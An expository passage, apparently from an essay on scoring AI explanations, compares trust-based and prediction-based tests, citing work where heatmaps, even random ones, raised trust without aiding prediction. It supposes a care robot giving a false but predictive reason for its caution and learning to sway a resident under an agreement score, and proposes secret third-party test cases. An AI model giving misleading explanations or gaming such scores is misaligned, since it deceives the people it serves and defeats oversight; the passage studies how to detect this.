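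Mayne and colleagues had language models make the predictions, but some evidence also comes from people. Sevastjanova and El-Assady's *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* cites studies in which heatmaps highlighting the words that most influenced a language model did little or nothing to help people predict its output. In one experiment, even random heatmaps increased people's trust in the model's predictions. A score based on trust would therefore have rewarded heatmaps that a score based on prediction would have shown to be unhelpful.

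An agent could still do well on a prediction test without giving its real reason. If the ice usually melts by noon, the robot could tell residents that it doesn't go out in the morning. They would predict most of its decisions correctly without learning that ice was the reason. The test would need to include an icy afternoon or a mild morning, when the false rule and the real reason lead to different predictions. Someone other than the robot's designer should choose the test cases and keep them secret until the robot has given its explanation.

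This kind of score also doesn't penalise the robot when a resident understands it and still thinks it is too cautious. If the home scored explanations by agreement, the robot would learn to tell her about Rose.
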